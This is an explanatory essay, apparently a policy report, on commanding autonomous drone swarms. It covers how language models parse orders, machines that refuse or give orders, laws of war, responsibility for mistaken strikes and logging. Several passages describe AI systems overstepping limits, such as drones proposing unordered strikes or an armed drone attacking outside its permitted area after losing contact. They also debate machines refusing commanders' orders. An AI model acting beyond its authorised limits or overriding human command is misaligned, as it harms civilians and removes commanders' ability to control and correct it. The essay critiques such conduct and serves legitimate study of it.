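A commander might order a group of machines to "find the launcher in the valley and destroy it before noon, but stay away from the farm". The commander has not specified a distance, so the software may choose 200 metres, which could be sensible for a flight path but far too close for an explosion. The software must also determine whether a drone that finds the launcher at 11:59 may still strike at 12:01. A human subordinate would fill such gaps using training and an understanding of why the farm matters, whereas a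 model relies on its own training, as the drones that proposed attacking white pickups may have done.

Words may also refer to things that the machines have not yet found. Young and Kott give the example of a soldier who tells robots to watch a shed at the back of a building. If the robots have not mapped that area, their data contains no shed to match the word. Software that picks the nearest similar object instead will appear to have understood the order.

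Small error rates add up when an order has several conditions. Suppose an order contains five, and a translator preserves each one 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will drop or change at least one condition in about one order in 20. If a second, equally reliable model then interprets the result, the figure rises to almost one in ten. Most of those errors might be harmless, such as a slightly longer route, but losing the instruction "stay away from the farm" would be dangerous.

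As a safeguard, the system can repeat the order before acting, as soldiers do over the radio. This works only if the repetition is generated from the tasks that the machines will actually carry out. If a language model writes both the tasks and a summary, the summary may mention the farm while the tasks leave it out. A map showing the planned routes, the chosen target and a 200-metre circle around the farm would be a better check, if the software draws it from the tasks. The commander could then see that the circle is too small. Ordinary code can also enforce the most important limits. For example, it can block any strike inside a forbidden zone, whatever the language model has written.

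A capable model can also prompt the commander to say which launcher they mean. That is better than guessing, but each question takes time, and so does each map. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into four parts, and plain language is likely to save time mainly on the last, expressing a plan as commands, and perhaps on some of the planning. It helps much less with deciding whether a blurred vehicle is a launcher or a milk tanker. If looking and judging take 25 of the 30 seconds for each approval, an orchestrator that eliminated the other five would raise the limit only from 20 machines to 24.

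## Could a machine give orders to soldiers, or refuse an order?

Software like an orchestrator could also send tasks to people, for example by telling an artillery crew which target to hit next. Whether such a message is an order depends more on the possible consequences for a crew that declines it than on its wording.

### From information to orders

The table shows what a machine might send to the crew of a gun within range of a launcher.

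| What the machine sends | Example | What the crew may do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | There is a vehicle by the bridge, probably a launcher | Use it or ignore it |
| Recommendation | This gun has the best shot at the launcher | Weigh it and decide |
| Task that the crew may decline | Fire at the launcher, or report that you will not | Decline, perhaps with a reason |
| Order backed by military law | Fire at the launcher | Obey, unless the order is unlawful |

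Refusing an instruction is an offence only if the instruction is an order. In Britain, a soldier who disobeys a lawful command can face up to ten years in prison. The armed forces' definitions of command describe a person, so a machine's message is not an order by itself, however it is worded.

Current weapons mostly send information and recommendations. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, a 2021 law article by Grimal and Pollard, describes how a modern fighter's radar can identify a threat, lock on to it and offer the pilot the option to fire. This is a recommendation, because the pilot still decides. Osborn's *Soldier-Controlled Autonomous Robots Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes a US Army experiment in which four robot vehicles scouted and called for indirect fire, such as artillery fire. Soldiers supervised them from two converted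 armoured vehicles, so the calls were at most requests from a human-led team. The robots attacked only when people directed them to.

The bidding scheme in the Johns Hopkins missile simulation comes closer to assigning tasks, since the software worked out which ship should fire. If a real crew had to approve each launch, they would receive the result as a task they could decline.

An officer can turn a task assigned by software into an order without giving the software any authority. Suppose a colonel orders a battery to fire at every target the software assigns. A gunner who refuses then disobeys the colonel, even though the colonel has never heard of the target. The gunner must still refuse a clearly unlawful attack, but may have only a set of coordinates to judge it by. The gunner can judge much better if the software also sends the image it used to classify the target and allows time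 to look at it.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect more people to work under machines. They call a team of people under the control, supervision or command of an AI a "minotaur", and a team in which a person directs the machines a "centaur". Their reason, as summarised in Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, is that AI is better at the thinking tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones. An army might therefore still need soldiers for physical tasks after it no longer needs them for planning. Soldiers may not welcome this. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people.

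Grimal and Pollard ask whether a plane could outrank its pilot, but they don't settle the question. Its computer might calculate that a shot was lawful and likely to turn the battle, while the pilot held fire on instinct. If the battle were then lost, should the pilot face a court martial? Punishment would defeat the purpose of having a person check the machine. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning. If that warning had been an order to pass on the alarm, he would have committed an offence by using good judgement.

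### China's simulated commander

*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, June 2024) describes a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. Researchers modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. It has supreme authority in computer war games involving all branches of the Chinese military, but the researchers keep it inside the laboratory.

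Copying human flaws makes sense given the program's purpose. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), which apparently describes the same project, presents the virtual commander as a way to run simulations of joint campaigns without people taking part. Planners could then test a plan many times with a commander that makes realistic mistakes. The virtual commander gives orders only to simulated units, not to soldiers.

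China's official position is that no soldier should take orders from a machine. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the Chinese military's newspaper for articles stating that human commanders keep the final decision or responsibility when AI is used. The number of these articles rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number mentioning AI rose 2.6-fold. The newspaper argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim acknowledges that counting keywords in an official newspaper shows the military's public commitment but cannot show what its officers believe.

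Practice could change even if this position does not. Purges have removed five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and some American researchers think China's leaders may look to AI to compensate for inexperienced officers. An officer too inexperienced to judge an AI's recommendation may simply follow it, much like an order. Lim adds that officers who fear the purges may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that decision-support software would learn from those false reports.

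### The case for machines that refuse

Grimal and Pollard mainly discuss orders that people give to machines. They use "embodied AI" to mean a machine that can refuse an order to use force, and they distinguish it from an autonomous weapon, which can decide to use force. One of their examples is a missile that detects a hospital next to its target and turns away or destroys itself.

Their argument starts from the legal duty to take feasible precautions in an attack. If a machine can make an extra check that would spare civilians, a commander will sometimes be obliged to use that machine. They add that a machine able to make such a check must also be able to say "no", just as soldiers on the ground can when a target is not what headquarters expected. Commanders would therefore have to use machines that can refuse, and eventually to respect their refusals.

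The duty to use the check is easier to accept than the duty to respect a refusal. Grimal and Pollard allow that a commander with few such weapons may save them for a place where they would protect more people. A warning alone can also prevent a mistaken attack. If D reports that the supposed launcher is a bus, the commander benefits from D's check whether or not D can refuse. The power to refuse matters mostly when nobody can respond to the warning in time, or when the commander ignores it.

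Grimal and Pollard also argue that machines are free of pressures that keep soldiers from refusing, such as the fear of prison or of looking like a coward. Soldiers who refuse can't be sure that a court will support them. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was unlawful. The American courts would not consider that argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court had acquitted a major who refused to work on a computing project that might have supported the same war. The court relied on the major's freedom of conscience.

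Programmers would have to choose between such standards. American doctrine tells soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, while German doctrine also covers orders that violate human dignity or serve no military purpose. Grimal and Pollard consider the American standard too narrow for a machine and human dignity too vague to program. They propose a test in stages:

1. The machine checks that the order is authentic.
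2. It checks that the target is military, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and that the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It repeats these checks as the situation changes.
3. It compares the order with other applicable law and with its own side's rules of engagement, and looks for signs of motives such as revenge.
4. If the order fails any check, the machine refuses. Otherwise it lets the attack go ahead.

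The article's diagram of this test shows how easily a legal rule can be misstated when it is turned into instructions for a machine. In the diagram's second stage, the machine checks whether the value of the target is excessive compared with the military advantage, and refuses if the answer is "no". Under the actual rule, it should check whether the harm to civilians is excessive, and refuse if the answer is "yes". This must be a slip, because the text gives the rule correctly, but a programmer who copied the diagram would build a machine that refused when it found nothing excessive.

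Grimal and Pollard suggest that their test might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown by detecting the airliner's identification signal. This is plausible because the crew misread signals that a separate check could have read correctly. The test would have helped much less when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado, because a check based on the computer's mistaken classification would not have flagged the attack.

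### Obedience, refusal and the right to hold fire

A machine that always obeys will carry out an unlawful order, but one that may refuse is no longer strictly under command, because its own assessment helps to decide whether it acts. Armies accept this from soldiers, whom they can question, train and punish. Grimal and Pollard concede that docking a robot's pay would probably not motivate it, and that the simple answer to a wrongful refusal is to reprogram the machine.

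A machine's refusal can be treated as obedience to an earlier order. The C-RAM system will not fire into the zones it marks around friendly aircraft, and this does not weaken anyone's command, because people set the rule. *R-HTN* (2026) describes software agents that similarly follow standing directives. If a user's command would violate one, they look for another way to achieve what the user wanted. The paper compares them to guide dogs, which refuse to lead their owners into traffic.

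This works well for a rule that software can test, such as a boundary on a map, but less well for one that needs judgement, such as whether harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who wants to give unlawful orders could also change the directives, unless somebody outside that commander's control sets them. Letting a weapon look for another way is also risky, because it might make an attack that nobody ordered. For example, a drone forbidden to attack a launcher beside a school might instead attack the launcher's crew on the road.

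*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) shows that the effects of refusal depend on its kind. It compares an agent that ignored moral obligations with four that could depart from their task on moral grounds. Some of these pursued the best outcome, some enforced fixed norms, and some did both. The agents differed in their rescue results, how often they completed the assigned task, and how well they kept to the norms. Two agents that combined both approaches still behaved very differently, because one also gave weight to its commitment to the assigned task. Leaving a task to rescue someone may be admirable, but it departs further from command than staying put does.

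A stricter design lets a machine refuse to fire but never fire without authority. An attack then goes ahead only if a person approves it and the machine does not refuse. Grimal and Pollard argue that a fault is less dangerous in a machine that can only refuse, because the machine can't authorise force.

Suppose a commander gives 1,000 orders to attack, ten of which are mistaken or unlawful. A machine refuses 90 percent of those ten, but also 5 percent of the 990 sound ones. It prevents nine bad attacks and blocks about 50 sound ones, so about 85 percent of its refusals are wrong. If a refusal only makes the commander review the order, preventing nine bad attacks is well worth about 50 unnecessary reviews. But if most refusals turn out to be wrong, commanders may start to override them out of habit.

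The design fails where holding fire is dangerous. If soldiers are pinned down and waiting for covering fire, a mistaken refusal may kill them. A ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and if its defensive weapon wrongly refuses to fire, it has no second chance. An enemy could also exploit the rule by disguising launchers as ambulances. Refusal is useless once a weapon can no longer turn away. The design also does not help when the person and the machine make the same mistake.

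Someone also has to decide whether a person may overrule the machine. Grimal and Pollard distinguish three strengths of refusal. In passive refusal, the machine states its objection but accepts a similar order if the person gives one. In active refusal, it rejects the order but will still consider similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future. For a nuclear launch they recommend passive refusal, which cautions people but leaves the decision to them. It therefore stops only those willing to listen. Requiring a second officer to confirm the repeated order would make deliberate crimes harder, but it would also slow urgent defence. A commander might reasonably want different rules for a missile interceptor and a drone hunting vehicles on a road.

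### Can mission command include machines?

In mission command, a commander trusts subordinates to depart from the plan if that serves the commander's intent. This makes it a natural model for machines that must act when their radio link fails. But Bunker (2020) argues in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command, because machines have no sense of honour, integrity or self-sacrifice.

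Bunker examined each of the US Army's seven principles of mission command. The table shows the verdicts, as summarised in a review by the Croatian officer Viher (2020), beside the revised ones that Hepworth and colleagues proposed six years later.

| Principle | Does it apply to machines? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
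| Shared understanding | Partly: logical, but not moral | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Bunker thought machines could handle intent, orders and initiative only in problems that mathematics can define well, and that they did much worse than people as situations grew more complex. Those views needed re-examining once language models could interpret loosely worded orders. Bunker's view of trust has held up better. Trust between soldiers grows out of shared experience and is mutual, whereas a commander can have confidence in a machine that doesn't trust anyone.

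Both assessments seem to overstate software's ability to accept risk. Software can calculate that a route has a 20 percent chance of ending in an ambush, but accepting that risk means being willing to answer for the result. The Chinese military newspaper's argument that only a person can bear the risks of war applies here too.

Hepworth and colleagues base their revisions partly on a fictional story. A commander tells a robot vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the only practical detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

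The story illustrates disciplined initiative well, but it is not evidence that a machine can exercise it, because its writers chose the ending. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding, which makes their "yes" for shared understanding hard to test. The example is also a poor guide for weapons, because the vehicle exceeded its limit to save a life and the extra risk was small. An armed drone that relaxed its limits in the same way when it lost contact might attack outside its permitted area because the commander had wanted the launcher destroyed.

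Mission command could therefore give machines more freedom in some decisions than in others. A drone could have wide freedom to choose its route, wait or turn back, but none to add to its list of targets. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show which missions they are fit for and where they belong in the flow of information. This could be useful as a label for tested abilities, but it would be misleading if soldiers thought they had to obey a robot of higher rank.

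### When a leader assigns a target that looks civilian

A machine can also give an order to another machine. In one of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, an AI in a command centre orders a humanoid robot to secure a block and obtain information "by any means necessary". The robot should ask what this means. If it can't ask, it should assume the order covers only lawful means, and refuse to torture anyone even if its own side's manual permits it. The same duty applies whether a person or a machine gave the order.

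A disagreement about facts is harder. Suppose A leads the group and assigns D to attack vehicle 1, which A identifies as a missile launcher. D flies closer, and its software classifies the vehicle as a bus. D should hold fire, then check that it is looking at the right vehicle. A may have changed the track number, as happened on the Vincennes, or the launcher may have driven off and a bus taken its place.

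If it is the same vehicle, D's report should count for a lot. In the valley with 1,000 objects, A's report alone meant a 50 percent chance of a real target. If D has the same error rates as A and makes its errors independently, its contrary report lowers that chance to 10 percent. If B had also looked and agreed with A, the chance would have risen to 90 percent, and D's report would bring it back to 50. A majority vote would not reflect that drop, because A and B would outvote D two to one.

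If D refuses, A must also not offer the target to another machine. Suppose the vehicle is a bus, and C, D and E would each independently mistake it for a launcher 10 percent of the time. If A asks only D, the chance of an attack is 10 percent. If A asks each in turn until one accepts, the chance rises to 27 percent. D's refusal should therefore bar the whole group from attacking the vehicle until a person has resolved the disagreement.

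This gives every machine a veto, so one mistaken machine can block an attack on a real target. If five machines each look at a real launcher and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will object. A machine under enemy control could also block every attack by reporting buses everywhere. The operator needs a way to exclude a machine that keeps raising false objections. A should not be able to exclude machines by itself, because it could then remove the one machine that had looked closely.

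D should send the operator its picture, the time and its reason for objecting, along with A's original report. The operator may find that D has mistaken a launcher's canvas cover for the side of a bus, and approve the attack. If the operator's link has failed, A can send D to look again from another angle or give it a different task, but has no authority to overrule the objection.

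## What does the law require, and who answers for a mistaken attack?

Suppose no machine objects, and C destroys a bus that A has reported as a missile launcher. The laws of war contain rules on who must check a target and what commanders must do about the people under them, though they do not mention robots that assign tasks to one another. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. Some of its rules also bind those states as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they consider it a legal duty. Governments disagree about how many of the rules are customary law.

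### Who decides when machines allocate the targets?

Article 57 of the protocol makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for the main precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low, and refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Someone must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but the article does not specify who. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that this duty covers only people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. Switzerland at first accepted the precautions only for commanders at battalion level or above, a reservation it withdrew in 2005.

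If the operator has marked a launcher and the machines choose C over D to strike it, the operator has decided on the attack and the machines have only divided the work. Their choice can still affect civilians, because C may carry a larger charge than D or approach over a school. Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between military targets of similar value to attack the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose vehicle 1 scores 9 in an auction and stands beside a market, while vehicle 3 scores 8 and stands in an empty field. If the scores leave out the danger to people in the market, C will attack vehicle 1, which is the wrong choice under Article 57. The method that Mammadov and colleagues tested has this fault. Before the launch, people would have to add a term for harm to civilians to the scores or take vehicle 1 off the list.

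If the operator orders the group to destroy any launcher in the valley, it is harder to say who decides on the attack, because no person has seen the vehicle that C attacks. Governments have mostly answered that the legal duties stay with people. According to the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. On this view, the people who launched the group made the decision to attack in the sense of article 57, and A's choice of a vehicle does not count as one. They had to check beforehand, by testing the recognition software, limiting the area and time, and finding out what else was in the valley. In the example with 1,000 objects, half of the objects that A reported were harmless. A commander who knew this and let C strike on A's report alone could hardly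 claim to have done everything feasible, because B could have taken a second look.

This leaves open how much a single decision may cover. A commander could treat the whole mission as one attack and weigh the expected harm once, or treat each strike as an attack that needs its own assessment. Article 51 limits the first approach by forbidding bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town or village as one. The commander's assessment can also go out of date without anyone making a new decision, for example if refugees enter the valley an hour after the launch.

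If the radio link fails, most of the precautions will need to have been taken before launch. As Britain reads the law, an operator who cannot reach C has no duty to recall it. But the commander must be able to justify both choosing a weapon that cannot be reliably recalled and having it set to attack when it receives no messages.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Article 43 defines a state's armed forces as organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates. These forces must have a disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. The crew that operates the five machines belongs to such a unit, and the machines are its weapons. The machines are not a unit themselves, because nobody can discipline them.

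Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by members of the armed forces under their command and other "persons under their control", and to act against those who commit them. Under article 86, superiors can face criminal or disciplinary penalties for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and failed to do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Lawyers call this command responsibility. It would apply if an operator deliberately sent C to attack a market and a commander who had seen earlier attempts did nothing.

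The rule doesn't transfer easily to machines. It holds superiors responsible for failing to stop someone else's breach, and C cannot commit a breach if the law places no duties on it. Courts or governments could extend the rule by analogy, so that a commander who knew that C kept mistaking buses for launchers would be responsible for not grounding it. In most such cases the extension would add little, because a commander who knowingly sends C out again can already be held responsible for that decision.

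The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, and someone who honestly mistakes a bus for a launcher has no such intention. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but negligence could not. Most mistaken attacks are therefore unlikely to end in a conviction for war crimes, whether a person or a program made the mistake.

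They can still breach the duty to take precautions, and article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable for compensation where appropriate. A state can also pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed aboard the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. A state's payment does not depend on finding one guilty person, so it is better suited to errors that pass through several machines, but it also puts less pressure on any individual to prevent the next error.

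### What do the policies on human command require?

Governments have also set out what they expect of command in two texts that are not legally binding. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on conventional weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. One calls for these weapons to be used "within a responsible chain of human command and control" to ensure accountability. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains a very similar phrase. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The declaration covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets, and calls for systems that defence personnel can audit and switch off.

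Both phrases require a chain of people. They allow A to assign targets to C, as long as a person in the chain has set the limits of A's task and answers for those limits.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, has more force, but only inside the department, whose leaders can change it. Since 2012 it has required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that American officials avoided the word "control" because it might imply constant human input. An American delegation argued at the UN talks that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. It added that automation can carry out a judgment. That is true if somebody has already made the judgment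 with that kind of situation in mind.

The 2012 version required a weapon to stop or seek further input if it could not complete an attack as its operator intended. The 2023 version keeps this rule and the one on lost communications. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link, it may attack only a target that an authorised operator had already selected. When jamming starts, C may therefore finish an attack on the launcher that the operator has marked. If A then finds a second launcher and assigns it to C, C must not attack it, because A is not an authorised operator.

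The lost-link rule does not cover autonomous weapons, which may select targets without an operator. Most of these must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. If it lost its link, the same drone could have to hold fire under one approval but be free to attack under another. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive, which could change any of these rules.

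### What did governments agree in Geneva?

On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts will write it and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The states chose the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", the conference's president told AFP in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

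The decision places no new limits on any weapon. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief replied that a binding treaty was still possible. Most governments seem to want one. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

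The experts will probably start from a set of elements that they adopted by consensus in early September. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that this text is not binding either. Its definition of these weapons can apply to groups, because it covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without its operator intervening.

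In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination, which covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been covered, because the battery can fire without it. The chair of the talks said that the new phrase means the same, but Sari doubts this. In a network, one machine may detect the target, a second confirm it and a third attack, and these roles can change from minute to minute, so nobody can be sure in advance which combination will form the weapon system.

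Under the new wording, A and B may be parts of a weapon system even though they carry only cameras. The five machines can form 21 combinations with at least one searcher and one striker. This complicates the legal review of new weapons that article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. A review of C alone would miss a false report from A, and a test of A with C would miss an error that arises when B passes the report on. Sari adds that equipment that is not itself a weapon might need such a review merely because it can contribute to an attack, and that it is unclear whether governments intended this.

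The definition also affects how limits work. The December 2025 draft called on states to restrict the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a system may make by itself. Suppose the limit is three attacks, and a group of a hundred drones carries one explosive charge each. If the whole group counts as one system, it has to stop after three attacks, but if each drone counts as a system, the group can make a hundred, because no drone can reach the limit. A future instrument should specify which definition applies, since armies buy drones in large numbers to make many attacks.

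Before the experts adopted the text, the chair explained how the group understood it, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can attack by itself would therefore seem to meet the definition even if its users require an operator to approve each attack. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" must be chosen by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack. A particular formation qualifies, but a class of targets from which the system picks individual objects does not. This is close to the American distinction between one formation of tanks and a model of tank. Under this reading, a weapon ordered to destroy any launcher in the valley would count as autonomous.

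The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter limits. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons may attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a military target while it carries soldiers, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a drone arrives. The restriction would prevent a mistaken attack on such a bus. It would not have saved the bus that C destroyed, because A had classified that bus as a launcher, which is military by nature.

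### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for the deaths that a truly autonomous weapon causes. He assumed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and he rejected three candidates. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose wrongly, and they have less influence over its choices as it learns from experience. The commander cannot predict or control which targets it picks. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for others to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

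The argument depends heavily on the claim about the commander. Armies hold officers responsible for artillery fire even though nobody can predict where each shell will land. Sparrow thought holding them responsible became less fair as weapons became more autonomous. But a commander can know the error rate without knowing which strike will go wrong. If tests show that one strike in 200 hits a civilian vehicle, a commander who authorises 400 strikes should expect two such hits. The commander could not have foreseen that C would hit this bus, but did accept that the group would probably hit something like it. If nobody has measured the rate, somebody still chose to use the weapon without knowing it.

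The political theorist Marcus Schulzke also rejected Sparrow's conclusion. Soldiers are not fully autonomous either, because a chain of command limits what they may do and divides responsibility among decision makers at different levels. He argued that if autonomous weapons operate inside such a chain, their creators and the military and civilian superiors who set their limits can share responsibility for what the weapons do.

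In October 2015, for example, the human crew of an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, after mistaking it for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. The American investigation found equipment failures and errors by the crew, by soldiers on the ground and at headquarters. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. This outcome fits Schulzke's account, since several people were each responsible for a part. It also shows a weakness in that account, because each person's share can be too small for a serious penalty even when the total harm is very large.

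How designers divide control can also shift responsibility. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, contrasts two American air-defence systems. Commanders of Aegis warships write their own rules for how the system may operate on each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose among modes that engineers programmed earlier, so how a Patriot battery operates depends more on what its designers intended, whereas the Aegis rules reflect the commander's intent. If a group of drones attacks the wrong object because of a rule that came with the software, it makes sense to look first at the people who wrote and approved it.

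An army that chooses a leaderless swarm because it resists jamming also makes it harder for a commander to foresee what the swarm will do, and foresight is one of the usual conditions for blame.

### Meaningful human command and advance directives

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", a phrase that doesn't specify how much control is enough. Hepworth and colleagues consider it too limiting for highly autonomous machines because it implies that a person closely manages their actions. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the purpose and limits and the machines work out the details. Armies already treat subordinates this way. But commanders who have little ability to predict or stop the group they command can be blamed for harm they could not prevent.

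Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, tries to address this problem in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, others so slowly that a person stops paying attention, and swarms do too many things at once. Devitt therefore suggests that people make the important decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

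Before signing such a directive, commanders would work with the machines in training and simulation. Engineers would slow down fast actions so that people could judge each step, and speed up slow ones. For a swarm, they could run many simulations and show commanders the range of results. Commanders would then authorise specific actions for specific situations, with expert advice and without time pressure. After an incident, investigators could compare what the machines did with what the directive allowed.

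The medical comparison is imperfect, since patients accept risks to themselves while a commander accepts risks to other people. Devitt also concedes that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges from interaction, and leaves its exact legal and ethical requirements to later work. A vague directive would be little better than none. An order to attack any launcher in the valley authorises everything about C's strike except that it hit a bus. Suppose the directive instead requires two independent looks, sets a boundary and a time limit, and allows no more than three strikes. If C then attacks on one report that it has counted twice, the commander has not authorised the attack. Responsibility shifts towards the people who built and tested the software, unless the commander knew that it could not tell a relayed report from a second look.

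### A misidentifies, B relays and C strikes

Suppose A misidentifies the bus as a launcher. B forwards the report without checking it, and C treats the two messages as independent evidence. This double counting can make a 50 percent chance appear to be 90 percent. C then attacks. Although A made the first mistake, all three machines contributed to the result, and none can be held responsible. Which people may be held responsible depends on what an investigation finds.

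| Finding | Who may have to answer | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| In tests A often took buses for launchers, and the army used it anyway | The officials who approved it, and the commander if they had told the commander | Test results and approvals |
| B's message did not indicate that it repeated A's report | The people who designed and tested the messages | The messages, with the origin of each report |
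| The commander allowed attacks on a single report in a valley with a bus route | The commander | The order and its limits |
| The operator had a clear picture of the bus and time to look at it, but approved the strike at once | The operator | The operator's screen and the time of each action |
| The operator had 40 machines and 15 seconds for each decision | The superior who assigned that many machines | Staffing orders and the queue of requests |
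| The operator sent a recall, and C received it but attacked | The people who built, tested or maintained C | C's record of messages received |

More than one person can be at fault for a mistaken attack, and one person's fault does not cancel another's. The operator is the easiest to blame, because they acted last and the log records their approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Verbruggen warns that operators may approve a strike without critically assessing the machine's recommendation, and that this erodes their legal and moral responsibility. Any inquiry should therefore consider how many machines a superior assigned to each operator.

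A mistaken attack may also happen when everyone acted well. For example, the tests may have been thorough, the error rate low and the commander's limits tight, and A may still have mistaken a bus under a tarpaulin for a launcher. It would be unfair to punish anybody for that, just as it would be if careful soldiers had made the same mistake. But it is tolerable for nobody to answer for the attack only if people really took care, and without records investigators can't tell this case from one in which nobody tested A.

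### What would the logs have to contain?

To trace the error, investigators would need A's original picture of the bus, the time and place it was taken, A's classification and how confident A was in it, and the exact version of the recognition software. A log can record that A classified the bus as a launcher, but seldom why. With the picture and the software, engineers can repeat the classification, change details such as the tarpaulin, and find out which of them caused the mistake.

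Each message needs an identifier, the sender and receiver, and the identifiers of any earlier reports it is based on. B's message would then show that it came from A's report and contained no new observation. The log should also record any change of track number, like the one that misled the captain of the Vincennes. C has to record which reports it combined, its resulting confidence, which rule allowed the attack, and why it took the target instead of D or E.

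The order of events can be hard to establish when the machines' clocks disagree. Suppose the operator sends a recall at five seconds past noon, and C receives it at once but strikes a second later. If C's clock is two seconds slow, its log puts the strike at four seconds past noon. The recall then appears to have come too late, although C received it in time and struck anyway. The machines should therefore synchronise their clocks and also number events in the order in which they happen. C's log would then show that it received the recall before it struck, even if its clock was slow.

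C's own log will probably be destroyed with C. C could send its records before the strike, but a 500-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second, and every transmission can reveal C's position. A 100-byte message could name the reports C relied on and the rule it applied, and would take less than a hundredth of a second to send. A would bring the picture home if it survived. A weapon without any radio, such as the later version of Russia's V2U, leaves investigators with only the wreckage and whatever its makers know.

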